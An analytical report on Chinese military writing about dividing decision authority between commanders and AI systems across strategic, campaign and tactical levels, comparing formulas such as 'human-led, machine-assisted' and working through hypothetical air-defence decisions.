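# Human-led, machine-assisted decision-making in Chinese military thought: who decides at each level of command

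## Levels of command, decision loops and the Chinese debate

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants artificial intelligence in its headquarters as well as in its weapons. Under the Chinese formula "human-led, machine-assisted" (人主机辅), humans make decisions and machines supply information, options and calculations. Officers, military scholars and defence engineers have argued in print since about 2017 over how far this division should apply. Many would let machines make the fast decisions of combat and keep decisions about the war itself for people. Others want humans to decide at every level of command, and a minority expects machines to take over most decision-making.

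### Intelligentized warfare

PLA theorists describe the modernisation of their force as a sequence. Mechanization supplies modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. Informatization links them and turns what their sensors pick up into data. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes the next step, intelligentization, as a response to the success of the first two. In its account, a modern, connected force produces so much data that it needs AI to manage it and to speed up decisions.

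Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's name for war that would rest mainly on AI and autonomous systems. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, the Japanese defence researcher Iida (2022) quotes Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University, who define it as warfare "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods".

The idea entered the Party's official language on 18 October 2017, when Xi Jinping called for faster development of military intelligentization in his report to the 19th Party congress. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) quotes the line. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, by the Japanese colonel Takagi (2025), states that the 2017 congress did not mention the concept, but the quotation contradicts this. In its 2015 defence white paper, a public statement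 of military policy, the government was still planning for "informatized local wars". The 2019 white paper described war as evolving towards informatized warfare and cautiously forecast intelligentized warfare, which it placed "on the horizon".

Chinese writers disagree about how much intelligentized warfare differs from informatized warfare. Li Minghai of the National Defense University treats it as the war of a new age, as different from its predecessor as tanks and aircraft were from spears and swords. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call it the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position, in which the answer depends on how far AI develops. If intelligentized warfare is a real break, the headquarters itself might have to change, rather than just using AI as a better computer.

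### Three levels of war

The PLA distinguishes three levels of war. Strategic decisions concern the war as a whole, such as when to start fighting and when to stop. They belong to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party and state body, chaired by Xi, that commands the PLA.

The next level down is the campaign level, which Western armies call the operational level. It covers a large operation within the war, such as a blockade or a landing. A campaign commander decides, for instance, how to divide a limited stock of missiles among the forces taking part. The tactical level covers a single engagement. For example, an officer in an air-defence battery decides whether to fire at a particular aircraft.

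Yuan Yun and two co-authors from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, sorted decisions in much this way in a 2019 article that Iida summarises. In their scheme, tactical decisions cover launching attacks, campaign decisions cover planning operations and allocating resources, and strategic decisions cover starting and ending combat and controlling weapons that can cause mass casualties. The decisions differ in speed as well as importance. A leadership may deliberate for weeks over going to war, while the battery officer may have seconds to decide, and may face the same choice again a minute later.

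### The decision loop

PLA writers usually describe that tempo with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. In the air-defence battery, the radar picks up an object (observe). The crew works out what it is, where it is heading and what its operator probably intends (orient). The officer chooses to fire, wait or warn (decide), and the battery launches or holds (act). The result changes the situation, and the loop begins again. A side that completes the loop faster forces its opponent to respond to a situation that has already changed.

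This is why AI appeals to the PLA. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District wrote in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, that intelligent combat systems can shorten the loop because they can see, understand, learn and think. The PLA also wants help with the "decide" step because of weaknesses among its own officers. For years it has complained of "five incapables", which Wang and colleagues list as difficulty judging a situation, understanding superiors' intent, making operational decisions independently, deploying forces and handling surprises.

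Of the loop's four steps, Wang and colleagues consider existing AI well suited to observing and orienting, for example to finding and classifying targets. They argue that deciding and acting in the confusion of combat may require a robust internal model of the world, including physics, causes and social risk, which the systems of late 2025 lacked. They accept that many firing decisions are still clear enough for a machine to make. Because their judgement concerns one generation of technology, it will become outdated sooner than the loop.

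### Advising, deciding and executing

Decision authority is the right to choose an action and have it carried out. A machine can work inside the decision loop without holding this authority. Software that ranks three firing plans advises the commander, and a missile that steers itself towards the target its crew has picked executes the crew's decision, but neither chooses what to attack.

The border between supporting a decision and making it is easier to define than to keep in a real design. In January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air-defence brigade of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, described a new style of precision strike in *PLA Daily* (Wang and colleagues translate the key passage). Commanders would no longer fix in advance which weapon strikes which target. The force would work from a target list that changes in real time, and a system would compare the available weapons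 and the damage each could do, assign the strikes and close the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. Gao and Chen call this a decision-support system, but they describe it as assigning strikes autonomously. The machine would therefore choose the weapon and, it seems, give the order to fire, leaving humans in control of the target list at most.

A system's advice can also narrow a commander's decision, even when the commander formally keeps the authority to make it. Yuan and Zhao, two other writers whom Wang and colleagues cite, warned in 2024 of "information cocoons", in which a commander considers only the explanations and options that the system presents.

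Military writers have a further set of terms for where the human stands in relation to the loop. Applied to the battery, they work like this:

- **Human in the loop:** the machine acts only after a human has approved the particular action. The computer proposes to fire at one aircraft and waits for the officer.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The computer fires at whatever it classes as hostile unless the officer vetoes the shot.
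- **Human out of the loop:** the machine selects and carries out the action, and no human can intervene in time.

Whether an officer is on the loop or out of it depends on time as much as on design. Suppose the officer needs five seconds to understand what the computer is about to do and veto it. A slow drone allows enough time for that, so the officer is on the loop, but a missile that leaves only three seconds puts the officer out of the loop, even with the same console and software.

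The words "particular action" also matter. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones and lets the drones divide up tasks among themselves, such as reconnaissance of several targets. That operator can approve the mission but can hardly approve each drone's part in it. A statement that a human is in the loop therefore means little unless it specifies which decision the human makes. For example, a general may approve every campaign plan while the weapons that carry it out select their own targets.

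### What the Chinese texts can prove

The PLA's binding documents could settle which decisions it will give to machines, but most of them are unpublished. The CMC issued a new outline for joint operations in November 2020. It also updates the "military strategic guidelines", which serve as China's military strategy, but has not made them public in recent years. Writing for War on the Rocks in June 2020, Dahm found the Chinese military opaque about its AI strategy even while its officers debated the subject among themselves.

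Congress reports and white papers are public and carry the leadership's authority, but they are short and general. They establish that intelligentization is policy. On the question of command, the South China Morning Post reports that Beijing has repeatedly said AI should not replace humans in battlefield decision-making. That position is too broad to settle whether it is enough for an air-defence officer to have a veto.

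Textbooks carry the next most weight, because officers learn from them and senior people approve them. Articles by staff of the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University rank below textbooks. The two institutes have produced the successive editions of the PLA's main strategy textbook, and the university trains commanders from the rank of senior colonel upwards. An article by one of their researchers may well reflect work in progress inside the institution, but it is signed and commits only its author. Writers from branch schools and field units, such as the air-defence brigade above, are further from the people who draft regulations, though closer to the equipment.

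Much of the debate takes place in *PLA Daily*, the CMC's own newspaper, where Takagi counted about 370 articles on military theory in 2023 alone. In a typical signed article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) speculate about a technology their army does not yet have. Such an article shows that an idea is in circulation and that the newspaper's editors found it fit to print, but not that the army plans to adopt it. Wang and colleagues add that news and opinion pieces lean towards the Party's positions and may leave out weaknesses that the Party would rather not discuss. When contributors openly disagree about machine command, therefore, the leadership has probably not settled the question.

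Technical journals and purchasing records are a different kind of evidence. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. It found that the PLA was seeking, among other things, AI-enabled decision-support systems to help it decide faster. Unlike an essay, a purchase request shows real demand. But as Gao and Chen's example shows, the term "decision support" doesn't specify who gives the order. Demand also doesn't prove use. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications discussed AI that speeds up the OODA loop only conceptually, with no concrete application or publicised result.

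### The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*

Among the published texts, the *Science of Military Strategy* comes closest to doctrine. China's National Defense University released a revised edition in August 2020, drafted by a team led by Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang. Joel Wuthnow of the U.S. National Defense University compared it with the 2017 edition in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief. He classes the book as teaching material rather than doctrine, but thinks the drafting team probably had access to classified documents, including the strategic guidelines, and drew on them.

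The drafters write in their postscript that war is shifting from informatization to intelligentization and that the book had to adapt. A new section in the chapter on war planning describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization", but still under the heading of informatized local wars. Most chapters on the individual services now list intelligentized capabilities as something to develop. The navy chapter, for example, calls for research into intelligentized equipment.

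The revision contains much less on humans and machines in command. The additions Wuthnow describes concern the character of war, the equipment of the services and the organisation of the force, and they include no rule for dividing decisions between officers and machines. The new material in the chapter on strategic decision-making deals with how to balance forces between the main theatre and other regions. The drafters also added a section on the Party's political work in wartime, which they justify partly by the psychological warfare and incitement to defect they expect in informatized and intelligentized wars. They therefore treat intelligentization as a reason for closer Party control over people.

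The gap is wider at the campaign and tactical levels. When Wuthnow wrote in 2021, the latest edition of the companion textbook on campaigns dated from 2006, and the core tactical texts were also old. So at the two levels where machine authority is most in question, officers were learning from books written before the discussion began.

### Surveys of the debate

Pollpeter and Kerrigan made the most direct attempt to measure opinion, in an October 2021 study for the American research organisation CNA. They collected 52 articles by Chinese writers, published between October 2017 and December 2020, 69 percent of them in *PLA Daily*. Thirty-four of the articles mentioned human-machine teaming, in which people and intelligent systems work together. Most of the writers who addressed command wanted humans to keep it, while a minority expected machines to replace human commanders.

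Those results outline the debate but do not show how widely each view was held. Pollpeter and Kerrigan give no article counts for "most" and "minority", and the figure of 34 measures only how often the subject arose. The heavy share of *PLA Daily* articles may also bias the sample, since the newspaper answers to the Party's military leadership and so has reason to favour human command. The collection also ends in 2020, two years before ChatGPT changed the Chinese writers' view of what staff work a machine could do.

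Later surveys are larger but cover different questions. Takagi read every theory article that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. There were roughly 370, of which 132 dealt with the military use of AI, and 40 of those discussed its use in decision-making. Some writers held that AI cannot fully replace human commanders, while others expected a stage when it would dominate battlefield decisions. The division that CNA found was therefore still present after large language models arrived, but Takagi does not say how many writers took each side.

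Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. They started with a few journals and followed leads from one to another until they had 16, and for some articles they had only abstracts. They study kill chains and logistics, and do not sort authors by their views on who should command. An earlier CSET study of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 focused on how AI would affect military capabilities and strategic stability rather than on who should command. The CNA survey remains the best of these guides to the balance of opinion on command, although it reports a majority without giving a count.

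## What the Chinese formulas for human-machine decisions mean

Chinese military writers build their formulas from a few characters, including 人 (human) and 机 (machine). Some formulas use 主 (main, leading) and 辅 (auxiliary) to rank the two. Others use a word such as "collaborative", "joint", "mixed" or "fused" to describe how they work together, but do not specify which prevails if they disagree.

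Even a formula that ranks human and machine can leave open who proposes courses of action, who decides among them, and who, if anyone, can stop the action afterwards. Different people or machines can hold these powers. A commander who picks from a computer's list decides without proposing, and an officer with only a veto can block an attack but cannot order a different one.

### Human-led, machine-assisted, and its reverse

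人主机辅 literally means "human main, machine auxiliary". *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review for a Chinese electronics journal, gives it a fairly demanding definition. With a machine's help, people pose the problem, set the goals and limits, plan how to solve it and work in stages towards a decision, on which they have the final say. A general who picks one of three finished plans from a computer still decides, but the computer has done much of the work that this definition gives to people.

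It is unclear who coined the four-character form, but the idea is older than the 2025 review. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, whose collection of articles ends in 2020, translate a phrase from two Chinese writers, Chen and Cong, as "human-oriented and AI-assisted" command, but do not give the Chinese characters. Chen and Cong thought more advanced AI might end this arrangement.

On 30 June 2022, the *PLA Daily* article *浅议军事指挥决策智能化融入* ("A brief discussion of integrating intelligent technology into military command decisions"; Zhou, Liu and Zhang, 2022) called for a division of labour with 人为主导、机器为辅, "humans leading, machines auxiliary". This phrase is a close Chinese forerunner of 人主机辅, which could be a contraction of it, though engineers may have arrived at the shorter form separately.

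Zhou and colleagues also use the principle loosely in the 2022 article. In the same sentence, they set the aim of moving from "assisted decision-making" (辅助决策) to "intelligent decision-making" (智能决策). Elsewhere they want human judgement to come in "at key moments", but they give no rule for identifying those moments. A commander who intervenes only then leads in a weaker sense than one who approves every plan.

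The reverse formula, 机主人辅, means "machine main, human auxiliary". Li and colleagues assign it to routine operating decisions, such as allocating resources or scheduling production, which have few outside influences and a largely fixed procedure. The machine runs the process and people step in only when a case becomes complex, so the machine makes the final decision in ordinary cases.

PLA writers had described this reversal years earlier without using the four characters. In *PLA Daily* on 15 January 2019, Li Minghai predicted that machines would at some point move from supporting human decisions to making the decisions themselves, with humans in support. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report this as a minority view in their collection.

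A narrower version appeared in *PLA Daily* (11 February 2020). The contributor wanted people to move from the main role (以人为主) to a supporting one (以人为辅) in data cleaning, information searches and pattern recognition. This reversal applies to handling data, not to choosing a course of action. A headquarters could follow both formulas at once by letting a machine lead in sorting radar returns while an officer decides what to attack. The same contributor called informatized war a war with "humans in the loop" and intelligentized war one with "data in the loop". The second phrase omits humans but does not assign the decision to anyone else.

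### Collaborative, joint, mixed and fused decisions

人机协同决策, "human-machine collaborative decision-making", is the broadest of the common terms. Dong Jianmin used it in *China National Defense Daily* on 13 February 2019, in an article that Iida summarises. Dong expected such decision-making to become the main method of command because a commander's brain cannot absorb so much fast-changing information. Dong wanted a system that would analyse the battlefield by itself and prompt commanders to make the decisions.

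That answer comes from Dong's description, not from the term itself. Zhou and colleagues use 人机协同决策 for the whole arrangement, then have to add the rule that humans lead. Civilian researchers use the term even more broadly. In *迈向人机共生时代* ("Towards an era of human-machine symbiosis"), a review of the psychology of such systems, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe that humans still make the decisions in most of them. They think machines may gradually come to dominate the process, which they would still call collaborative decision-making.

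Who makes the final decision can also change what a team chooses. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment with risky economic decisions in which humans led some human-machine teams and had equal rights with the machine in others. The human-led teams made far more aggressive choices and kept taking risks after failures, while the equal teams were sometimes too cautious. Economic decisions in a laboratory are a poor substitute for combat, but the result is a reason not to treat the two arrangements as interchangeable just because they share a name.

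人机共同决策, "human-machine joint decision-making", is a stronger claim than collaboration if read literally. It seems to give the machine a share in the choice, whereas a machine that only prepares options can still be said to collaborate. Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen used the term in *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2020. According to Iida, they argue that today's command systems are external tools that supply the commander with information. In intelligentized war, they expect a "command brain" (指挥大脑) to merge with the human brain and extend it, and joint decision-making to become the predominant method.

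Xu and Yang's image makes it hard to ask who decides, because it does not treat human and machine as separate and able to disagree. Iida's summary also includes no rule for settling a disagreement. Xu and Yang probably did not mean to give the machine an equal say over the purpose of a war. A week earlier, writing with Fu Wanjuan, they had described humans setting goals and AI carrying out orders.

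Iida also found 人机混合决定, "human-machine mixed decisions", but does not attribute it to a particular writer. The word for "mixed" or "hybrid" (混合) had official backing by then. According to Zhu and colleagues, the national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017 made "human-machine collaborative hybrid-augmented intelligence" a core direction of development. That phrase describes a kind of technology. Li and colleagues later used "hybrid" for both systems with a human in the loop and automated processes led by a machine, so readers can't tell from the word who decides.

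人机融合, "human-machine fusion", also has a wide range of meanings. In July 2019 Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao wrote in *PLA Daily* of an "integration" in which humans and machines would stop being master and servant and become partners (Iida gives the phrase only in English). *Research status of collaboration and optimization method for human-machine fusion system* (Wang, Wen and Xiang, 2024) treats fusion as a key factor in the form of future war. Li and colleagues use it as a general category that includes both human-led and machine-led decisions.

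### One decision under each formula

Suppose a headquarters has to put an enemy airfield out of action, and its software drafts three plans. Plan A fires missiles tonight, Plan B sends drones before dawn, and Plan C jams the airfield's radar and waits a day for aircraft. The software ranks A first, but the commander prefers C because A would use up missiles the force will need later. If the commander also preferred A, most of the formulas would produce the same attack.

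| Formula | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人主机辅 (human-led, machine-assisted) | The software, within a task the commander has set | The commander, so C goes ahead | Probably the commander, until the weapons are beyond recall |
| 机主人辅 (machine-led, human-assisted) | The software | The software, so A goes ahead | The staff, if the case counts as complex |
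| 人机协同决策 (collaborative) | Either or both | Open | Open |
| 人机共同决策 (joint) | Either or both | Both, if they can agree | Before launch, either one by refusing to agree; afterwards, open |
| 人机混合决定 (mixed) | Either or both | Depends on how the headquarters combines the two views | Open |
| 人机融合 (fused) | Hard to separate | Hard to separate | Open |

Under the machine-led formula, the commander's control depends largely on who may declare a case complex. A commander who may do so can interrupt plan A because of the worry about missile stocks, and so effectively has a veto. If only the software can flag a case, it may detect nothing unusual and fire.

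If joint decision-making requires the commander and the machine to agree, a disagreement means no attack, which may be the worst option available. An army could avoid this by letting the commander break ties, but the arrangement would then be human-led in practice.

A mixed decision can produce a plan that neither party put first. One way to mix the two judgements is to have each party score every plan out of 100 and average the two scores. Suppose the software gives A, B and C scores of 90, 70 and 60, while the commander gives them 40, 75 and 80. With equal weights the averages are 65, 72.5 and 70, so B wins and the headquarters sends the drones. If the software's scores count for 70 percent, A wins with 75. If the commander's count for 70 percent, C wins with 74, just ahead of B on 73.5. Whoever set the weights, perhaps an engineer years before the war, therefore had a large part in choosing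 the attack.

In the fused case, the disagreement might never appear, because software that shapes what the commander knows about missile stocks could lead the commander to prefer A from the start. The record would show a human approving the plan, but it would be hard to tell afterwards how much of the choice was the commander's.

None of the six names refers to stopping an action. Even under a strictly human-led procedure, a commander who chose plan B might have no way to recall the drones. A contributor to *PLA Daily* (2020) warned on 7 May that as AI develops, human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear, in everything from drafting tactics to making strategic decisions. A rule about who chooses the plan would not prevent that loss of supervision.

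### The engineers' version

Military essays mostly use these terms as slogans or forecasts. The 2025 review by Li Zhe, Wang Ke and their co-authors treats them as design options. A defence technology innovation centre was among its funders, but it covers medicine and driving as well as war. The authors divide a decision system into two layers. One gathers data from different sensors, combines them and analyses the situation. The other makes the decision, in one of three ways that depend on the task:

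- **Human-led:** for open-ended tasks with high uncertainty. The machine strengthens human judgement and a human stays in the loop.
- **Machine-led:** for tasks with lower uncertainty. An automated process runs the decision, with models of human thinking built into it.
- **Collaborative:** for tasks where human and machine strengths complement each other. The two cooperate as equals.

Three-level schemes such as that of Yuan Yun and colleagues divide authority first by level of command. The engineers divide it by uncertainty, so a single air-defence battery could need both methods in one afternoon. The machine would decide how to respond to an incoming missile on a predictable path in airspace closed to civil traffic, while the officer would decide what to do about an unidentified aircraft near an airline route.

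Li and colleagues do not always use this criterion. When they define the four-character formulas, they sort decisions by type: humans lead strategic decisions, machines lead operating decisions, and managerial decisions call for 人机共商, "human and machine deliberating together". Those categories suit a company better than an army, and the examples include production scheduling and traffic planning. The two ways of sorting often agree, since strategy is usually uncertain and routine work usually isn't. They differ when a junior officer faces an uncertain situation, which is common in war.

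The criterion also assumes that someone can tell beforehand how uncertain a task is. *PLA Daily*'s *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("A look at uncertainty in intelligentized operational command"), published on 5 November, gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that intelligent technology has made the battlefield more transparent without removing uncertainty from command, and that the remaining uncertainty is present in every link of the chain but harder to see. A task could therefore look safe to give to a machine because the uncertainty is hidden within the system.

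The engineers also depart from the usual meaning of the loop terms. Li and colleagues define "in the loop" in the familiar way, but they define "on the loop" as humans and machines having equal decision rights, while the human watches a display and intervenes when the machine cannot cope. A right to interrupt is weaker than an equal right to choose. In the airfield example, a commander who can only interrupt can block plan A but cannot order plan C. Two engineers could therefore both promise a system with a human "on the loop" and build quite different controls.

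Their military examples come mostly from abroad. A table lists eight military decision systems, all American programmes or products, though Britain's BAE Systems developed one. They include the Aegis combat system on warships, an artillery command system, a missile-defence network and Palantir's Gotham data platform. The table gives each system's purpose, features and developer, but does not class any as human-led, machine-led or collaborative.

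Aegis shows why that would have been useful. Li and colleagues credit it with automatically detecting, tracking and destroying aircraft, missiles and ships, and with supporting commanders' decisions. It could therefore count as machine-led in one use and human-led in another. They also say that human-machine systems cannot yet operate independently where safety is critical, because the means of establishing trust are immature and ethical limits apply. This is hard to reconcile with their praise for automatic destruction unless a human supervises it, and the entry does not mention supervision.

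The review covers one Chinese model for military command, which Wang Yuhu and Liu Wei published in 2023. The model uses battlefield intelligence, experts' rules and a map of the environment to assess the situation and suggest decisions. Li and colleagues note that it depends on people labelling its data well, and that its human and machine parts work together less efficiently when events are sudden. The model fits 人主机辅 because it leaves the decision to someone else. It is evidence of what Chinese researchers were designing, but not of what the PLA has put into service.

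### Whether the terms have settled

Iida found that around 2020 Chinese military writers had no fixed term for cooperation between humans and AI in command. The examples were 人机共同决策, 人机混合决定 and 人机共同决定. The first and last differ only in their final word. 决策 usually refers to the process of making a decision, and 决定 to the decision itself. A careful drafter could use this difference to give machines a role in staff work but not in the final choice. Iida does not draw this distinction and reads the variety of terms as a sign that the writers had not agreed on how to divide the roles. Iida expected the vocabulary to become more consistent if they did.

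Five years later the engineers had not settled on one vocabulary either. The 2025 review uses "fusion" in its title and "human-led", "machine-led" and "collaborative" for the three methods in its abstract. The corresponding terms in its table of definitions are 人主机辅, 机主人辅 and 人机共商. Civilian computer scientists have since added another term in *以人为中心的人智协同决策* ("Human-centred human-AI collaborative decision-making"), where the character for intelligence (智) replaces the one for machine. Some of this variety is useful, since a classification needs several names, but it also prevents readers from inferring a system's design from its label.

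*PLA Daily* articles from 2026 show little sign of a single formula. In July the newspaper printed *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* (2026) ("Driving a leap in intelligentized command and control"), whose headline term refers to the technology and does not mention the human. On 18 October, *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (2026) ("Getting combat power from 'flexible command'") combined "centralised, unified command" with "dynamic delegation" (动态授权). "Dynamic delegation" concerns authority, which most of the older formulas do not address, but it could describe passing a decision either to a subordinate headquarters or to software.

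The clearest statement is in *PLA Daily*'s *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) ("How command competence can meet the challenge of algorithms"), published on 3 December. It credits algorithms with fast calculation, pattern recognition and processing large amounts of information, but leaves understanding complex situations, judging values and bearing ultimate responsibility to people. It calls human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions about war. These articles are a small sample of the newspaper's output, so an agreed term may still be in use elsewhere in the PLA.

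The December article is close in spirit to 人主机辅, but being responsible for a decision is different from having the authority to make it. An army can hold a commander responsible for an attack that a machine chose, as a navy holds a captain responsible for a ship while someone else is steering. To establish who decides, a regulation would have to state whose choice goes ahead when the commander and the machine disagree, and how long the commander has to decide.

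## The view that authority should depend on the level of command

Whether a human or a machine makes the final choice can depend on the decision. A machine could decide whether to shoot down a missile but only advise on whether to start a war. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most of the writers they surveyed held this view. They kept humans in command, especially of strategy, but gave them only limited control over machines in tactical combat. The writers agreed much less about the level at which direct human control should stop.

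### The April 2019 scheme

The fullest version that Iida describes appeared in *PLA Daily* on 18 April 2019. In it, three writers led by a researcher at the Academy of Military Science discussed each level of command separately.

At the tactical level, they saw the authority to select targets and permit attacks passing to AI at a growing pace, because machines react much faster than people. They argued that intelligentized command systems should in future have the authority to command air defence, missile defence and network defence (protecting computer networks against attack), because slow human reactions would otherwise cause failures.

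At the campaign level, they listed planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets and allocating resources. They expected authority to pass only partly to AI, which would speed up decisions and reduce the work involved. The English translation of Iida's paper says "conserve resources", which could suggest ammunition, but the Japanese original refers to saving labour.

Under this view, humans should have the final say at the strategic level over personnel, when to begin and end a war, and the control of weapons that can cause mass casualties. AI could assist with these decisions, but humans should keep that authority even if the technology improved dramatically.

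The authors also made exceptions at the tactical level. Humans should take direct command of an operation if it is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment.

The scheme includes target selection at two levels and gives machines a different amount of authority at each. At the tactical level, target selection probably means deciding which of several incoming missiles to engage, and at the campaign level, which airfields or headquarters to attack over the following days. An order that let machines "select targets" would therefore have to specify the level.

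The three tasks proposed for machine command are air, missile and network defence. In each, the enemy sets the pace, and a defender who does nothing may be hit. An attacker can often wait, so the argument from reaction time is weaker for attacks. The three tasks were examples, however, and the proposal may have been meant to include some attacks as well. Iida's summary also leaves open whether an officer could veto an ordinary shot, so the human might be on the loop or out of it.

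The article's title, 也谈智能化指挥"自主决策", means roughly "Also discussing 'autonomous decision-making' in intelligentized command". Chinese writers use "also discussing" (也谈) to join a debate someone else started, so the article was probably a response to an earlier one, which Iida does not identify.

The lead author is probably Yuan Yi, although Iida's English text has Yuan Yun. The Japanese text prints the given name as 芸, the ordinary Japanese form of the character that mainland Chinese writes as 艺 and pronounces *yi*. Chinese also has a separate character 芸, pronounced *yun*, which would explain the mistake. The bibliographies are further evidence for Yuan Yi. Iida lists a September 2019 article by "Yuan Yun" and others on mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite a November 2019 article on the same three subjects, with Yuan Yi among its authors.

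### Why authority might depend on the level

Iida's summary gives more conclusions than reasons. It mentions reaction time and saved labour, and the exceptions imply a concern with politics and complexity. The rest of the argument has to be reconstructed, partly from other Chinese writers' publications.

The simplest part of this view concerns reaction time. Some decisions, mostly in tactical combat, have to be made faster than a person can make them, and reserving them for a person amounts to deciding not to act.

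The volume of data is a more general problem. On 18 May, *PLA Daily* (2021) described decisions based only on a commander's experience as "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓) compared with the mass of data from a fast-changing battlefield. But a campaign headquarters receives reports from many batteries and may have more to read than any one battery. If data volume alone determined authority, the case for giving it to machines would be stronger at the campaign level than at the tactical level.

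However, a commander can cope with too much data without giving up the decision. In their 2022 article, Zhou and colleagues wrote that software could search large data sets for unknown patterns, generate courses of action and pick out the better ones, and test plans in simulation. This could shorten the staff's work while leaving the choice to the commander. Such help may be part of what Yuan and colleagues had in mind for the campaign level.

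The cost of a mistake is a reason for caution. Giving a decision to a machine makes sense, on a simple calculation, if its speed prevents more damage than its additional mistakes cause:

L × D > E × M

Here L is how much more often a human would decide too late, and D is the damage from a late decision. E is how much more often the machine would make a mistake, and M is the damage from a mistake. The following numbers are invented, with the machine making two more mistakes than a human in every hundred decisions.

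| Decision | Damage avoided by speed (L × D) | Damage from extra mistakes (E × M) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at one incoming missile | 40% × 10 = 4 | 2% × 50 = 1 | Machine |
| Fire the same shot with an airliner nearby | 40% × 10 = 4 | 2% × 5,000 = 100 | Human |
| Move launchers between sectors | 10% × 100 = 10 | 2% × 500 = 10 | Either |
| Open hostilities | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 2% × 100,000 = 2,000 | Human |

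With these numbers, the machine should take the ordinary shot and the leadership should decide on war, as in the 2019 scheme. The airliner example shows why a tactical decision might go back to a human. The campaign decision is evenly balanced, so a small change in any estimate would tip it. Real campaign decisions may not be so close, but many probably combine moderate time pressure with fairly serious consequences, which makes a partial transfer a natural compromise.

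Mistakes also matter less if someone can reverse them. If a network-defence system wrongly disconnects a server, a technician may be able to reconnect it within minutes. A headquarters can correct a bad campaign plan until its forces act on it. But neither an air-defence battery that has hit the wrong aircraft nor a leadership that has started a war can undo what it did. Decisions therefore do not simply become harder to reverse at higher levels of command. Of the three tasks that Yuan and colleagues wanted machines to command, network defence is the easiest to justify on this ground.

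Yuan and colleagues reserved strategic decisions for humans however good the technology became, so their argument cannot rest on the calculation alone. If a machine ever made fewer mistakes about war and peace than the leadership did, E would be negative and, by the calculation, the machine should decide. Their reason was presumably political. Before anyone can calculate D or M, somebody has to decide how much an airfield, a city or the loss of an ally matters, and what the war is meant to achieve. The scheme leaves those judgements to the leadership.

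According to the dissertation *China's Command Revolution*, Chinese leaders have tended to adjust their style of command across domains and levels of war, balancing political control against autonomy according to the risks and benefits. Yuan and colleagues would apply similar reasoning to software, varying its authority by level of command.

### One air-defence campaign at three levels

A hypothetical country has 24 mobile missile launchers and expects air attacks on a port, an air base and a power station. Foreign bombers are gathering just outside its airspace. Its leaders can fire first or wait.

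This is a strategic decision because firing would start the war. Under the 2019 scheme, software can only estimate how many bombers would get through if the country waited and how long its interceptors would last. The leaders decide to wait, and they appoint the general who will command the defence. The scheme reserves both strategic and personnel decisions for humans.

The general then has to divide the launchers, which is a campaign decision. The software predicts that half of the attacking missiles will head for the port, a third for the air base and a sixth for the power station, and it recommends 12, 8 and 4 launchers in proportion. The general is inclined to give the power station more, because it supplies the city's hospitals.

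Whether the general's view prevails depends on what Yuan and colleagues meant by transferring authority "in part". Iida's summary fits at least four arrangements:

- **Recommendation:** the software proposes 12, 8 and 4, and the general decides. The general gives up no authority, so this hardly counts as a transfer.
- **Division by task:** the software allocates the launchers and the general keeps the overall plan. The power station gets four, unless the plan itself gives it priority.
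- **Limits:** the general fixes the first allocation, and the software may then move up to two launchers at a time without asking.
- **Veto:** the software's allocation takes effect unless the general objects within, say, ten minutes.

The arrangements would also lead to different results once the fighting began. Suppose the general accepts the first allocation, but during the night the attack shifts towards the air base and the software calculates that four of the port's launchers should move there. It could move all four under the division by task, but under the limits it would need approval to move more than two.

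If the launchers need an hour to drive to the air base and set up, a general who takes five minutes to approve the move hardly delays it. Giving the machine authority here would mostly save labour, as Yuan and colleagues suggested. The general would have less time to decide which battery should use its last interceptors on a raid already under way.

If a missile approaches the port, the decision to fire is tactical, and under the scheme the air-defence system has the authority to make it. The system identifies the missile, chooses a launcher and fires without an officer's approval. If its radar then detects an unidentified aircraft near an airline route, an officer takes over.

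### Returning tactical command to humans

That handover works only if someone recognises the exception in time. Commanders can often identify politically sensitive operations in advance. If the power station were near a neutral country's border, the general could put its four launchers under direct human command before the fighting started.

Special objectives are usually known beforehand too, at least to the people who set them. For example, the general might want an enemy reconnaissance drone to reach the port and photograph a row of dummy ships. A system that shot the drone down would be doing its ordinary job but would ruin the deception. The general would have to tell the system to let the drone through or put an officer in charge of that sector.

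A complex environment is harder to plan for because it can develop during the battle. An airliner might stray off course, or the enemy might mix decoys with its missiles. If the exception relied on the system, the software would have to detect that the situation had become too difficult for it. An officer could keep watch instead, but might not have time to understand the situation and take over.

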